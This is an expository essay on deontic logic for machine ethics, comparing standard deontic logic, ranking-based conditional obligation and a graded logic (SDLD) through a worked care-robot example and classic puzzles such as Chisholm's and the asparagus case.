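# Representing degrees of value and obligation in logics for machine ethics

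## All-or-nothing obligation and what a degree could measure

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its questions include whether a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do each, and whether two duties can contradict each other. Scholars in the Islamic world were comparing "obligatory" with "necessary" by the tenth century, and European scholars were doing so before the fourteenth. The modern, symbolic subject took shape in the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral constraints into artificial agents, can use a deontic logic to write norms down exactly and to give a program rules for drawing conclusions from them.

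In the best-known deontic logic, an act is either obligatory or not. This is too coarse for an agent whose duties conflict, because it needs to know how much each duty matters before it can choose. Researchers have therefore tried to add degrees of obligation, desirability and value to the formalism. In *A Logical Framework for Graded Deontic Reasoning*, Fermüller finds very little research on logics that explicitly grade deontic statements. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) is funding his project on the subject at the Vienna University of Technology until the end of 2027. The fund's summary of the project mentions autonomous vehicles as one kind of system whose norms such logics could help specify.

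### Standard deontic logic

A possible world is a complete way things could turn out, which makes each proposition true or false. Relative to any given world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything that ought to be so is so there. The sentence "it is obligatory that p", written Op, is true when p holds in every ideal world. By definition, an act is permissible when it occurs in at least one ideal world and forbidden when it occurs in none. The actual world need not be ideal, so people can neglect their duties without contradiction. The semantics does impose one condition, called seriality, which requires that at least one world be ideal relative to each world.

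The system that matches this picture is standard deontic logic, SDL for short, or KD after its two characteristic axioms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, SDL takes over ordinary propositional logic (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"), including modus ponens, the rule that takes one from p and p → q to q. It then adds:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional ought to hold, and its "if" part ought to hold, then so ought its "then" part.
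- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, then so is Op.

Necessitation looks odd because it makes "it rains or it does not rain" obligatory. Logicians accept it because it keeps SDL among the normal modal logics, which are well studied, but few defend it on its merits.

Two consequences of these principles cause much of the trouble in graded logics. One is weakening, the inference from "ought p" to "ought p or q". Since p → (p ∨ q) is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → (p ∨ q)), and K then yields Op → O(p ∨ q). The other is agglomeration, the inference from "ought p" and "ought q" to "ought p and q". Since p → (q → (p ∧ q)) is a theorem, necessitation and two uses of K yield Op → (Oq → O(p ∧ q)).

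A designer can also define the ideal worlds by ranking all worlds from better to worse, assuming that the ranking has a top, and counting the best worlds as ideal. The resulting logic is again SDL. Even if the designer ranks a thousand outcomes, the truth of every obligation depends only on the top tier, so the logic treats the second-best outcome the same as a catastrophic one.

### Opposed duties

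Suppose you have promised Jones to meet him now, and have promised Smith, in a moment of distraction, that you will not. Let j stand for "you meet Jones". Both promises seem to create an obligation, and in SDL the two cannot stand together:

1. Oj, from the promise to Jones.
2. O¬j, from the promise to Smith.
3. Oj → ¬O¬j, which is axiom D.
4. ¬O¬j, from lines 1 and 3.

Line 4 contradicts line 2. The same contradiction appears in the possible-worlds semantics. By seriality, there is an ideal world v. Line 1 makes j true at v and line 2 makes ¬j true at v, but no proposition is both true and false at the same world. One could drop seriality and let the set of ideal worlds be empty, but then every proposition would be vacuously true in every ideal world, so everything would be obligatory.

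Directly contradictory promises are rare. More often, two duties are compatible in general and conflict only in particular circumstances. In an example that goes back to Plato, you have agreed to meet someone for lunch, but your child is choking and needs to go to hospital. "Meet for lunch" and "go to hospital" are logically consistent, but agglomeration combines the two duties into a single duty to do both. If ought implies can, it follows that you can do both, which is false.

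Machines will mostly run into this second sort of clash. People may write the rules "keep appointments" and "respond to emergencies" years apart, and the rules can be consistent until a situation arises in which a machine cannot follow both. A program that reasons in SDL then derives a contradiction just when it has to choose what to do.

Defenders of SDL can reasonably reply that O stands for what one ought to do all things considered. On that reading, the lunch appointment never enters the logic as an obligation, because the duty to the child has already overridden it. This saves the axioms but leaves the designer with the harder job of building another component that weighs the norms and passes those that prevail to the logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, SDL itself contains no mechanism for obligations of different weight.

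### A care robot with three norms

A small example makes the formalisms easier to compare. A patient has missed a dose of her medicine, and a care robot can do two things about it. Let r mean that the robot reminds her and t that it tells the nurse. Three norms apply:

- remind her;
- if you remind her, do not tell the nurse;
- if you do not remind her, tell the nurse.

The robot's two choices lead to four possible outcomes. The last column of the table gives each one a deontic value, a number for how good a world is according to the norms. The term comes from *Deontic logic for obligations that vary in degrees* (Gustafsson, de Lima and Peterson, 2009), but the figures are stipulated.

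| Outcome | Reminds the patient (r) | Tells the nurse (t) | Deontic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | no | 10 |
| w2 | yes | yes | 8 |
| w3 | no | yes | 5 |
| w4 | no | no | 0 |

In w1 the robot meets all its obligations. In w2 it reminds the patient but then shares her private information for no good reason. In w3 it fails to remind her but at least turns to the nurse, and in w4 it does nothing.

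If only the best outcome counts as ideal, SDL correctly yields that the robot ought to remind her and ought not to tell the nurse, but it does not rank the other three outcomes. Suppose the robot's loudspeaker has failed, so it cannot bring about w1 or w2. A sensible designer would want it to choose w3 over w4, but the original verdicts give it no reason to, and "do not tell the nurse" even favours w4.

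Writing the norms themselves into SDL causes a worse problem. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found it in 1963 with the example of a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he stays at home. The robot's norms have the same structure and can be written as Or, O(r → ¬t) and ¬r → Ot. The fact that the robot has not reminded her is ¬r. By axiom K, Or and O(r → ¬t) imply O¬t. By modus ponens, ¬r and ¬r → Ot imply Ot. Three sensible norms and one lapse therefore imply that the robot both ought to tell the nurse and ought not to, which is a contradiction under axiom D.

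Rewording the last norm does not help much. Moving its condition inside the operator, as O(¬r → t), removes the contradiction, but the formula then follows from Or by weakening, and so does O(¬r → ¬t), which gives the opposite advice. The designer cannot have meant a norm that, like its opposite, adds nothing to the others. The last norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning that it applies once another obligation has been violated. Almost all logicians now agree that SDL cannot express such obligations, and many write them with a two-place operator O(p|q), which means that p is obligatory given q. In that notation the robot's norms are Or, O(¬t|r) and O(t|¬r).

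### Does obligation itself have degrees?

Ranking the options below the top tier would help the robot with the broken loudspeaker. It is a separate and disputed question whether such a ranking means that *obligation* comes in degrees.

Gustafsson and colleagues think that obligation comes in degrees, and they distinguish two motives for saying so. Computer scientists want to describe states of a system as forbidden to a certain degree. Philosophers sometimes make the same claim about morality itself, which the paper illustrates with two cases. In the first, a group of people are about to drown on a sinking cruise liner, and you can rescue them easily and safely. In the second, the rescue is difficult and dangerous. You are obligated to rescue the people in both cases, but the argument goes that the obligation holds to a lower degree in the dangerous one.

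The two cases strongly seem to differ, but it is less clear how. Someone who thinks obligation is all-or-nothing can say that you ought to attempt both rescues, and that failing to attempt the dangerous one would be easier to excuse. Or they can say that the danger is a reason against going, which the easy case lacks, but that the reasons for going still outweigh it. The shipwrecks show that something here has degrees, but leave open whether it is obligation.

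W. D. Ross's moral theory gives firmer support for using numbers somewhere in the logic. Ross (1877–1971) argued that morality consists of several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties. They include keeping promises, repairing the wrongs one has done, showing gratitude and not harming others. Each identifies a feature that tends to make an act right or wrong, other things being equal, and each can be outweighed by another. The case of the lunch and the choking child fits this account. The duty to keep the promise remains even though the duty to help the child is stronger, and SDL cannot represent this.

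Ross held that some prima facie duties are more binding than others. The philosopher David McNaughton has objected that no coherent reading of this claim seems to fit the rest of Ross's view. *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?* (2010) tries to answer him with a new reading. Anyone who wants a robot to follow Ross also needs an algorithm that finds the most stringent duty in a given situation, and Ross denied that one exists. As McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain his position in *Deontological ethics*, all you can do is contemplate the possible acts and think about what speaks for each.

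In Ross's theory, the considerations that go into a judgement have degrees, but the judgement itself is binary, since on balance the act is either right or wrong. Thomas Hurka builds on this in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (2019). He concedes to his opponents that no act is *more wrong* than another, since an act is either permissible or not, but argues that acts can still be more *seriously* wrong. He compares being wrong to being over six feet tall, which, unlike being tall, has no degrees. Yet a person can be over six feet by ten inches or by only one, and the seriousness of a wrong act is like that distance above six feet.

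A more serious wrong calls for more guilt and, other things equal, more blame, but seriousness is hard to measure. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 but fulfils another of strength 6, while a second act violates a duty of strength 6 but fulfils one of strength 1. If seriousness is the strength of the violated duty, the first act is worse, 10 against 6. If it is the gap between the violated duty and the fulfilled one, the second act is worse, 5 against 4. Hurka prefers the gap when the duties concern doing good, because a man who ought to save ten people from drowning but saves only six, so as not to miss the start of a television programme, deserves some credit for the six. He doubts that the gap is right for a surgeon who kills one person and uses the organs to save five, because the five rescues do not seem to make the killing much less serious. A designer who gives norms weights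 will have to choose between these measures, knowingly or not.

Other philosophers go further and hold that right and wrong themselves come in degrees. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, holds that both vary on a continuous scale. Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, defends the "gradualist hypothesis", on which some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong at once. He distinguishes this from the platitude that murder is more wrong than speeding, which someone who thinks wrongness is all-or-nothing can accept in the way Hurka does. He opposes the binary theory, on which every act that has a moral status is either right or wrong, never partly both. Norcross (2006) thinks that because how much good an act produces is a matter of degree, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should evaluate acts only in terms that have degrees. Peterson reads this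 as ranking acts as better or worse without classing any of them as right or wrong.

Ordinary language gives the gradualists some support but doesn't prove them right. Fermüller thinks it is hardly appropriate to call "You should not kill innocent children", "You should not lie" and "You should be polite" equally true. A binary theorist can answer that they are equally true but differ in importance, just as "Paris is in France" and "the building is on fire" can both be true though only the second is urgent. The linguistic data that Fermüller cites are harder to dismiss, since speakers do attach words like "very much" and "barely" to what ought to happen. But people use much the same words to grade their reasons, confidence and indignation, so the data may not show that obligation itself comes in degrees.

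In formal terms, the dispute is over what the number is assigned to. On the binary view, a weight can apply to a norm, a reason or an outcome, but Op is either true or false. The gradualist view assigns the number to the obligation itself, so a formula can state that p is obligatory to a degree above 0.3. On both views, the robot still has to either tell the nurse or keep quiet.

### Six things a number may measure

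A value of 0.7 attached to the sentence "the robot ought to remind her" could represent at least six different quantities. A program that confuses two of them will behave badly even if its logic contains no errors.

A degree could measure the importance of a norm. The hospital might decide, before any patient arrives, that the rule about reminders matters more than the rule about not bothering the nurse. The FWF summary refers to this kind of importance when it mentions giving different norms different weights. The strength of a reason is closely related, and people often use the two interchangeably, but the strength of a reason depends on the situation. The same norm about reminders gives a strong reason when the missed pill is a heart drug and a weak one when it is a vitamin. A designer can set the importance of a norm once, but the strength of the reason has to be recalculated for every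 patient and every pill.

The last column of the care-robot table records the goodness of outcomes, which is a property of neither norms nor acts. Nearly everyone agrees that goodness has degrees, but Peterson is right that this agreement is no evidence for degrees of obligation. One can grade outcomes as finely as one likes and still treat rightness as binary, by calling an act right whenever no alternative has a better outcome.

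A degree could also measure how true a vague claim is. A dose that is five minutes late is not a missed dose, and one that is twelve hours late clearly is. At ninety minutes, it may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that the dose was missed, and on some theories the claim is then true to a degree. In Tom Dougherty's example, which Peterson discusses, a noisy party is not wrong at eight in the evening and is wrong at three in the morning, but whether it is wrong at midnight is indeterminate. Degrees of rightness need not involve such vagueness, because there could be a sharp boundary between acts that are right and acts that are somewhat right and somewhat wrong.

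Certainty that a norm applies is a different quantity, although it can be written the same way. If a sensor in the pill dispenser reports that the lid has probably stayed shut, the robot is unsure whether the patient took the pill, and better information would help. It would not help with the dose that is ninety minutes late, where the robot may know the time to the second. A number alone does not distinguish these readings. Dellunde and Godo (2008) attach a number r between 0 and 1 to a norm, and their framework lets r stand for either a degree of preference or a probability, with a different symbol for each. The distinction matters if, for example, there is a 5 per cent chance that a smoke alarm is genuine. The duty to get the patient out of a burning building is as important as before, but a program that had stored the 0.05 as a measure of importance would carry on sorting pills.

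Expected value, finally, combines goodness or seriousness with probability. It is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A case by Frank Jackson, which Hurka retells, shows why an agent may need it. A doctor has three treatments for a patient. One of the first two would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The third is safe and would cure him almost entirely. Judged by the facts, the third is certain to be wrong, because one of the others is better. A doctor who tried to minimise the *chance* of acting wrongly would therefore pick one of the first two, with a 50% risk of killing the patient. If killing him counts as 100 units of seriousness and leaving him slightly ill counts as 1, each of the first two treatments has an expected seriousness of 0.5 × 100 = 50, while the safe treatment has 1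 and is by far the better choice.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has applied the same reasoning to moral uncertainty. If an act is a small wrong according to the moral view you find slightly more probable, but the only alternative is a monstrous wrong according to a rival view, perhaps you should perform the act. That conclusion requires comparing the seriousness of wrongs across two moral theories, and it is far from obvious that they share a unit.

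### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Anyone who adds degrees to a logic has to decide what quantity they measure and also how much of the information in the numbers is meaningful. A distinction from measurement theory helps with the second decision.

On an **ordinal** scale, only order is meaningful, as with places in a race. On an **interval** scale, differences are meaningful too, as with degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. On a **ratio** scale, such as length, ratios are also meaningful, because zero means there is none of the quantity. A statement is meaningful on a scale if it stays true under every relabelling the scale permits. An ordinal scale permits any relabelling that keeps the order, an interval scale permits multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding a constant, and a ratio scale permits only the multiplication.

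In the care robot example, "w1 is better than w3" stays true on all three scales. "The drop from w2 to w3 is bigger than the drop from w1 to w2" is true of the values 10, 8, 5 and 0, where the drops are 3 and 2. But on an ordinal scale, the values 10, 6, 5 and 0 describe the case equally well, and they give drops of 1 and 4, so the statement is meaningless on that scale. "w1 is twice as good as w3" is likewise meaningless on an interval scale, which permits adding 10 to every value. The values then become 20, 18, 15 and 10, which leaves all the differences unchanged but makes w1 only a third better than w3.

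The type of scale a designer needs depends on the planned calculations. Picking the best available outcome requires only an ordering, while comparing expected values requires an interval scale. Adding up the weights of several duties requires a ratio scale, on which zero means "no duty at all". Without that fixed zero, adding the same amount to every strength can reverse the verdict. For example, one duty of strength 10 outweighs two duties of strength 4 each, 10 to 8, but raising every strength by 5 makes the single duty lose, 15 to 18.

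Hurka accepts this burden. He thinks that theories like his and Ross's need cardinal measures, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful, and even ratio-scale ones, and that intuition supplies them at least roughly. His example is that the duty not to murder is surely more than ten times as strong as the duty to keep a promise. He may be right, but the obvious way to check the factor is to ask how many broken promises would add up to one murder, and anyone who answers that no number would is in effect denying that there is a factor. People agree much more easily on orderings. Fermüller lists the type of scale among the open questions for a graded deontic logic.

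Gustafsson and colleagues assume that deontic value is cardinal, and the care-robot table follows them. The differences between the table's values are meaningful, but its zero point is arbitrary. The 0 beside w4 marks the worst of the four outcomes, and replacing it with another number below 5 would mean changing the rest of the column to keep the differences in proportion.

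## Deriving degrees from a ranking of outcomes

SDL uses only the top line of the care-robot table. Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1973 proposed a semantics that uses the lower lines too. *Report on "Axiomatizing Conditional Normative Reasoning"* (Parent, 2024) describes it as a widely accepted standard. The semantics ranks possible worlds by a relation "at least as good as". A conditional obligation O(p|q) is true when p holds in all the best worlds in which q is true. A plain Op is short for O(p|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it is true when p holds in all the best worlds overall.

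This clause contains no numbers, so Fermüller describes the degrees of goodness in such logics as implicit. The ranking places w2 above w3 but does not specify by how much. The order alone is still enough to deal with Chisholm's puzzle.

### Chisholm's puzzle on a ranking

With the conditional operator, the robot's norms are Or, O(¬t|r) and O(t|¬r), and all three are true in the table. The best world overall is w1, where the robot reminds the patient and does not tell the nurse, so w1 is also the best r-world. The best ¬r-world is w3, where the robot tells the nurse. Adding the fact that the robot has not reminded the patient causes no contradiction, because the ranking does not depend on which world is actual.

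The norms are also independent of each other, unlike in SDL. If w3 and w4 swap values, only O(t|¬r) becomes false. If w1 and w2 swap values, only O(¬t|r) becomes false, and if the value of w3 rises to 12, only Or becomes false.

The contradiction in SDL came from deriving both O¬t and Ot. O¬t still follows from Or and O(¬t|r), because if all the best worlds are r-worlds, they are also the best r-worlds. But Ot no longer follows from ¬r and O(t|¬r), because w1 is still the best world, and in w1 the robot does not tell the nurse.

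A drawback is that the unconditional obligations still describe the ideal after a lapse, so O¬t still favours w4, as it did when the loudspeaker was broken. In a review quoted by Kjos-Hanssen (2026) in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, the legal theorist Jaap Hage thinks that people want to use deontic logic to reason both about what is ideally the case and about what to do in the real world. He thinks it is hard for one logic to do both unless it handles them in separate parts. Van der Torre and Tan (2000) likewise argue in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* that some examples need more than one operator. They combine two operators that obey different inference rules, and using one rule in a proof can block the use of another later on.

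With the Hansson–Lewis clause, the designer has to supply the link to action. One way is to put every fact that the robot can no longer change into the condition, and have the robot do whatever is obligatory given that condition. The condition should leave out anything the robot can still change. If the loudspeaker works, ¬r is still the robot's choice. A robot that put its prediction "I won't remind her" into the condition would conclude that it ought to tell the nurse, and would count doing so as fulfilling its duty.

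James Forrester's gentle-murder puzzle shows the same danger more vividly. You ought not to murder, but if you murder, you ought to do it gently. A ranking on which a gentle murder is less bad than a brutal one makes both norms true, but someone who has not murdered should be guided by the unconditional norm.

### How orderly the ranking has to be

A numerical table ranks all outcomes in a single order, but a hospital may not be able to rank every outcome this way. Parent's project worked out which inferences remain valid when there is no such order. The table below lists the systems from weakest to strongest.

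| System | Requirement on the ranking | What the logic gains |
|---|---|---|
| E | none | the basic rules for conditional obligation |
| F | every condition that can be met has at least one best world | no condition that can be met makes both an act and its opposite obligatory |
| F+(CM) | every world that meets a condition is either among the best that do or worse than one of those | fulfilling one duty leaves the other duties in that situation standing |
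| F+(DR) | "better than" may need a noticeable difference (an interval order) | a duty that holds given "p or q" also holds given p alone or given q alone |
| G | all worlds stand in one line, with ties allowed, and every condition that can be met has a best world | a duty survives any further fact that it was permissible to bring about |

The first three rows omit transitivity, the principle that if w1 is better than w2 and w2 is better than w3, then w1 is better than w3. Most people assume it holds, but some moral philosophers and economists have challenged it. Parent found that requiring transitivity adds no axiom to E, F or F+(CM), at least on the two definitions of "best" he studied for this result. A designer who uses one of these systems therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute, because the valid inferences are the same either way.

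The definition of "best" matters elsewhere. A world is *maximal* if no other world is strictly better. It is *strongly maximal* if, in addition, every world it ties with is maximal. Suppose the hospital's scores are rough, so that one outcome counts as better than another only if it leads by more than 3 points. Then w1 (10 points) ties with w2 (8), and w2 ties with w3 (5), yet w1 beats w3. Both w1 and w2 are maximal, but w2 is not strongly maximal, because it ties with w3, which w1 beats.

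If "best" means maximal, the robot ought to remind the patient and may also tell the nurse. Given that it tells the nurse, the remaining outcomes are w2 and w3, which tie, so it no longer has a duty to remind the patient. Rational monotony, the axiom in the last row, does not allow a permissible act to remove a duty in this way. If "best" means strongly maximal, only w1 is best, so telling the nurse is forbidden and the case is no longer a counterexample to the axiom. This agrees with Parent's general result that strong maximality strengthens the logic of interval orders from F+(DR) to G.

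### The exam-grade problem

Rational monotony has a proviso, since a duty survives only those further facts that it was permissible to bring about. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who published a series of systems for contrary-to-duty obligations between 1997 and 2022, adopted a stronger condition without the proviso. They did not start from a ranking. They laid down conditions on which propositions are obligatory in which contexts, a context being a set of worlds. Kjos-Hanssen uses three of these conditions to derive an absurd result:

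- **5(b):** two propositions that are true in the same worlds of a context are either both obligatory in it or both not.
- **5(e):** an obligation that holds in a context also holds in any narrower context in which it can still be fulfilled.
- **5(f):** an obligation that holds in two contexts also holds in the context that combines them.

James is taking an exam with the grades A, B, C, D and F. Given that he gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A. Given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C. The derivation then runs as follows:

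1. Given A or B, the grade ought to be "A or C", by 5(b), because within this context that amounts to getting an A.
2. Given C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C", by 5(b) again.
3. Given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C", by 5(f).
4. Given B, C or D, the grade ought to be "A or C", by 5(e), because a C is still possible.
5. Given B, C or D, the grade ought to be a C, by 5(b).

So if James cannot get an A, he ought to get a C, even though he could get a B. In Kjos-Hanssen's other version, a man who cannot marry Alice, his favourite, ought to stay a lonely bachelor, even though he also quite likes her sister.

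The care robot has the same problem. Its two conditional norms, O(¬t|r) and O(t|¬r), correspond to the two assumptions about James. By 5(b) and 5(f), they imply that the robot ought either to remind the patient or to tell the nurse, but not both. Suppose another member of staff has set up an automatic message, so that the nurse will be told regardless of what the robot does. By 5(e), this obligation still holds, and the robot can fulfil it only by *not* reminding the patient. It would have to choose w3, worth 5 points, over w2, worth 8.

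The Hansson–Lewis clause satisfies 5(b) and 5(f) but not 5(e). The best of the four grades is an A, so the grade ought to be "A or C". Once an A is no longer possible, the best remaining grade is a B, so that obligation no longer holds. Rational monotony does not preserve it, because missing the A was not permissible.

A worse problem with the strongest version of the 1997 system is that it has only three kinds of finite model, as Kjos-Hanssen proves. The first has no obligations, the second has only trivial ones, and the third has a single forbidden world, which the only real obligation is to avoid. The robot's norms fit none of these, because O(¬t|r) requires it to avoid w2 and O(t|¬r) requires it to avoid w4. Kjos-Hanssen verified the proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

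The paper also contains a result that supports rankings. For one duty and one fallback that applies when the duty has been violated, the smallest model that satisfies 5(b), 5(f) and a further condition, 5(d), amounts to a ranking with three tiers. Worlds in the top tier fulfil the duty, those in the middle tier fulfil only the fallback, and those in the bottom tier fulfil neither. Something is obligatory in a context if and only if it holds in all the best worlds of that context, except that nothing is obligatory when only the bottom tier is left. Someone who gives up 5(e) can therefore return to Hansson's idea without assuming a ranking.

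### Exceptions are not violations

Like a violation, an exception changes what one ought to do, but it involves no wrongdoing. The philosopher John Horty has long argued that rankings handle exceptions badly. In his example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. If f stands for eating with your fingers and a for being served asparagus, the norms are O¬f and O(f|a).

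On the Hansson–Lewis semantics, these two norms imply that you ought not to be served asparagus. Suppose one of the best worlds contained asparagus. It would then be one of the best asparagus-worlds, so by O(f|a) you would eat with your fingers in it. But by O¬f you do not eat with your fingers in any of the best worlds. So none of them contains asparagus, and O¬a is true. Likewise, if a care robot ought not to call the nurse at night, but ought to call her if the patient asks for her, then the patient ought not to ask.

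In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, Parent (2026) calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. He also describes the opposite mistake, the drowning effect, in which a theory avoids the unwanted O¬a only by losing O¬f as well. A compliance checker would then have no general rule against which to record a breach.

Parent's solution is to rank worlds twice, by how normal they are and by how good they are. Each ranking comes from a list of explicit rules:

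- **Normality** depends on rules such as "people are normally not served asparagus" and "in a restaurant, they normally are". A world is more normal if it breaks fewer rules, and the more specific rules have priority. The less specific ones only break ties.
- **Goodness**, which Parent calls ideality, depends on the obligations. One world is at least as good as another if every obligation it violates is also violated in the other. A general obligation does not count as violated when a more specific one overrides it, so eating asparagus with your fingers is as good as eating soup with a spoon.

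One obligation can override another only if the two conflict, the first has a more specific condition, and meeting that condition does not violate the second. The last requirement distinguishes exceptions from violations. The asparagus norm can override the rule against eating with your fingers because being served asparagus does not break that rule. "Murder gently" cannot override the rule against murder, because it applies only when someone commits murder, which breaks the rule.

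The truth of O(p|q) then depends on two groups of worlds: the most normal worlds where q and p hold, and the most normal worlds where q holds and p does not. O(p|q) is true if the first group contains a world that no world in the second equals or betters. The rule against eating with your fingers still holds, because the most normal worlds contain no asparagus and eating with your fingers in them is a violation. Asparagus is no longer prohibited, because you violate nothing in some of the most normal worlds with asparagus. The norm "put your napkin on your lap" also applies when there is asparagus, as it should, while the norm against using your fingers does not.

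*An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), which had already combined the two rankings, explains the problem with a seemingly simpler method: taking the most normal q-worlds first and then checking what holds in the best of them. Under this method, whatever is normally the case ought to be the case. If patients normally forget their evening dose, then a patient forgets it in all the most normal worlds, including the best of them, so the method implies that she ought to forget it. Comparing the most normal worlds where she takes the dose with the most normal ones where she forgets it avoids this problem.

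Parent's system has no degrees, and he leaves priorities among obligations of different strength to future work. As a result, the system only partially ranks the care robot's outcomes. None of the robot's norms overrides another, so goodness depends only on which norms each outcome violates. World w1 violates none, w2 violates O(¬t|r), w3 violates Or, and w4 violates Or and O(t|¬r). This correctly puts w1 on top and w3 above w4. But w2 and w3 violate different norms, so neither is at least as good as the other, although the table gives them 8 and 5 points. The ranking also fails to place w2 above w4.

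### A logic with degrees

Gustafsson and colleagues go the other way and begin with a number for each world. They call their system SDLD, for standard deontic logic with degrees. Let d(w) be the deontic value of world w. They first convert these values to a scale on which the worst accessible world gets 0 and the best gets 1:

N(w) = (d(w) − d(worst)) / (d(best) − d(worst))

If all worlds are equally good, N(w) is 1 for each of them. The care robot's values of 10, 8, 5 and 0 become 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The degree to which p is obligatory is then

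O(p) = 1 − N(best world in which p is false),

or simply 1 if p is true in every accessible world. For the robot, this gives:

| Claim | Best world in which it is false | Its normalised value | Degree of obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (remind her) | w3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ¬t (do not tell the nurse) | w2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| r ∧ ¬t (do both) | w2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| t (tell the nurse) | w1 | 1 | 0 |

The degree is therefore the smallest possible loss from failing to do p, as a share of the whole range. If the robot does not remind the patient, the best outcome it can still achieve is w3, so it loses at least 5 of the 10 points. This measure is charitable because it assumes that an agent who neglects one duty will do as well as possible in everything else. The degree of the robot's duty to remind stays at 0.5 even if the robot does nothing whenever it forgets a reminder, and so always ends up in w4.

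"Do both" gets the smaller of the two degrees. The conjunction p ∧ q is false wherever p or q is false. The best of these worlds is either the best world where p is false or the best world where q is false, whichever has the higher value. Subtracting that value from 1 gives the lower degree, so O(p ∧ q) = min(O(p), O(q)). For the robot, min(0.5, 0.2) is 0.2, as in the table. By similar reasoning, O(p ∨ q) is never lower than O(p).

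It also follows that p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory to a positive degree. If O(p) is above 0, then p holds in all the best worlds. So ¬p is false in a world with value 1, and O(¬p) is 0. SDLD thus excludes dilemmas, as SDL does, but the authors also have a version that allows dilemmas by using a separate scale for each incommensurable value.

Deontic formulas in SDLD have the form O(p) > x, where x is at least 0 and less than 1 and p contains no other O, so one cannot write O(r) = 0.5 directly. Each x has its own accessibility relation, which picks out the worlds that are good enough at that level, meaning those with a normalised value of at least 1 − x. O(p) > x is true if p holds in all of these worlds. At x = 0, only w1 is good enough. At x = 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.7 and w2 is included. The robot reminds the patient in both worlds, so O(r) > 0.3 is true. At x = 0.5, the threshold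 is 0.5 and w3 is also included. The robot does not remind the patient in w3, so O(r) > 0.5 is false.

In the general definition of a model, these relations have to meet two requirements. At least one world must be good enough at the strictest level, x = 0, and any world that is good enough at one level must also be good enough at every more lenient one. The logic then has six axioms and rules, where ⊥ is a contradiction:

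1. Every tautology of propositional logic is a theorem.
2. From p and p → q, infer q.
3. (O(p → q) > x) → ((O(p) > x) → (O(q) > x))
4. ¬(O(⊥) > 0)
5. From p, infer O(p) > x.
6. (O(p) > x) → (O(p) > y), whenever x ≥ y.

Only the last axiom is really new. The rest are the principles of SDL, and O(p) > 0 behaves exactly like SDL's Op. Higher values of x also give SDL, but with a looser standard for which worlds count as ideal. Axiom 4 is stated only for 0, but axiom 6 extends it to every level. If O(⊥) > 0.7 were true, then O(⊥) > 0 would be too, which axiom 4 rules out.

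Gustafsson and colleagues state in their 2009 slides that a formula is a theorem of this system if and only if it is valid, but they give no proof. The claim is very plausible, because a single formula can involve only finitely many levels, and the standard methods of modal logic are enough to prove completeness for finitely many nested relations. The logic later appeared in an appendix on multidimensional deontic logic in Peterson's *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*.

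Because N depends only on ratios between differences, the degrees require only an interval scale. But they also depend on which outcomes are listed. Suppose the hospital gives the robot an arm, so that it could now knock the patient over, an outcome worth −90. The range grows from 10 points to 100, and the degree of Or falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while that of O¬t falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Reminding her still matters two and a half times as much as not telling the nurse. However, if the designer had programmed the robot to alert a supervisor before breaking any duty with a degree above 0.3, it would no longer do so before skipping a reminder.

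### Degrees after a lapse

Defining conditional duties like conditional probabilities, with O(p|q) = O(p ∧ q)/O(q), would not work for contrary-to-duty norms in SDLD. Because O(r) is positive, O(¬r) is 0, so calculating O(t|¬r) would mean dividing by zero. Gustafsson and colleagues reject treating degrees of obligation as probabilities at all. If they were probabilities, O(p) and O(¬p) would have to add up to 1, so for at least one of two corridors, a robot would have some degree of obligation to take it, even if it were free to take either.

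Their own definition applies the formula for O(p) to the q-worlds alone and renormalises the values, so that the best q-world gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the robot has not reminded the patient, only w3 and w4 are left, and their values of 5 and 0 become 1 and 0. Not telling the nurse leads to w4, so O(t|¬r) = 1 − 0 = 1. If the robot has reminded the patient, w1 and w2 are left, and their values of 10 and 8 become 1 and 0, so O(¬t|r) = 1 as well. The two duties get the same degree, although breaking the first lowers the original value by 5 points and breaking the second lowers it by 2.

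A designer can instead keep the original scale and measure how much is lost within the condition:

O(p|q) = N(best q-world) − N(best q-world in which p is false)

This gives O(t|¬r) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and O(¬t|r) = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. When q is a tautology, the best q-world has the value 1 and the formula gives the same result as before. The formula must subtract from the value of the best q-world, not from 1. Otherwise, a robot that had failed to remind the patient would have a duty of degree 1 to tell the nurse and a duty of degree 0.5 not to tell her, because even w3 falls short of the ideal.

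Renormalisation rescales the robot's duties after every failure, using only the outcomes still possible. Its duty to remind the patient had a degree of 0.5, but once it has broken that duty, its duty to tell the nurse has a degree of 1. This has some merit because an agent that has already done badly should not treat what it can still do as unimportant. If only two options remain and they don't tie, a robot that ignores duties below some threshold will never ignore the better one. But the same calculation also exaggerates small differences. If w4 had a value of 4.9 points instead of 0, O(t|¬r) would still be 1, although telling the nurse would make a difference of only 0.1 points.

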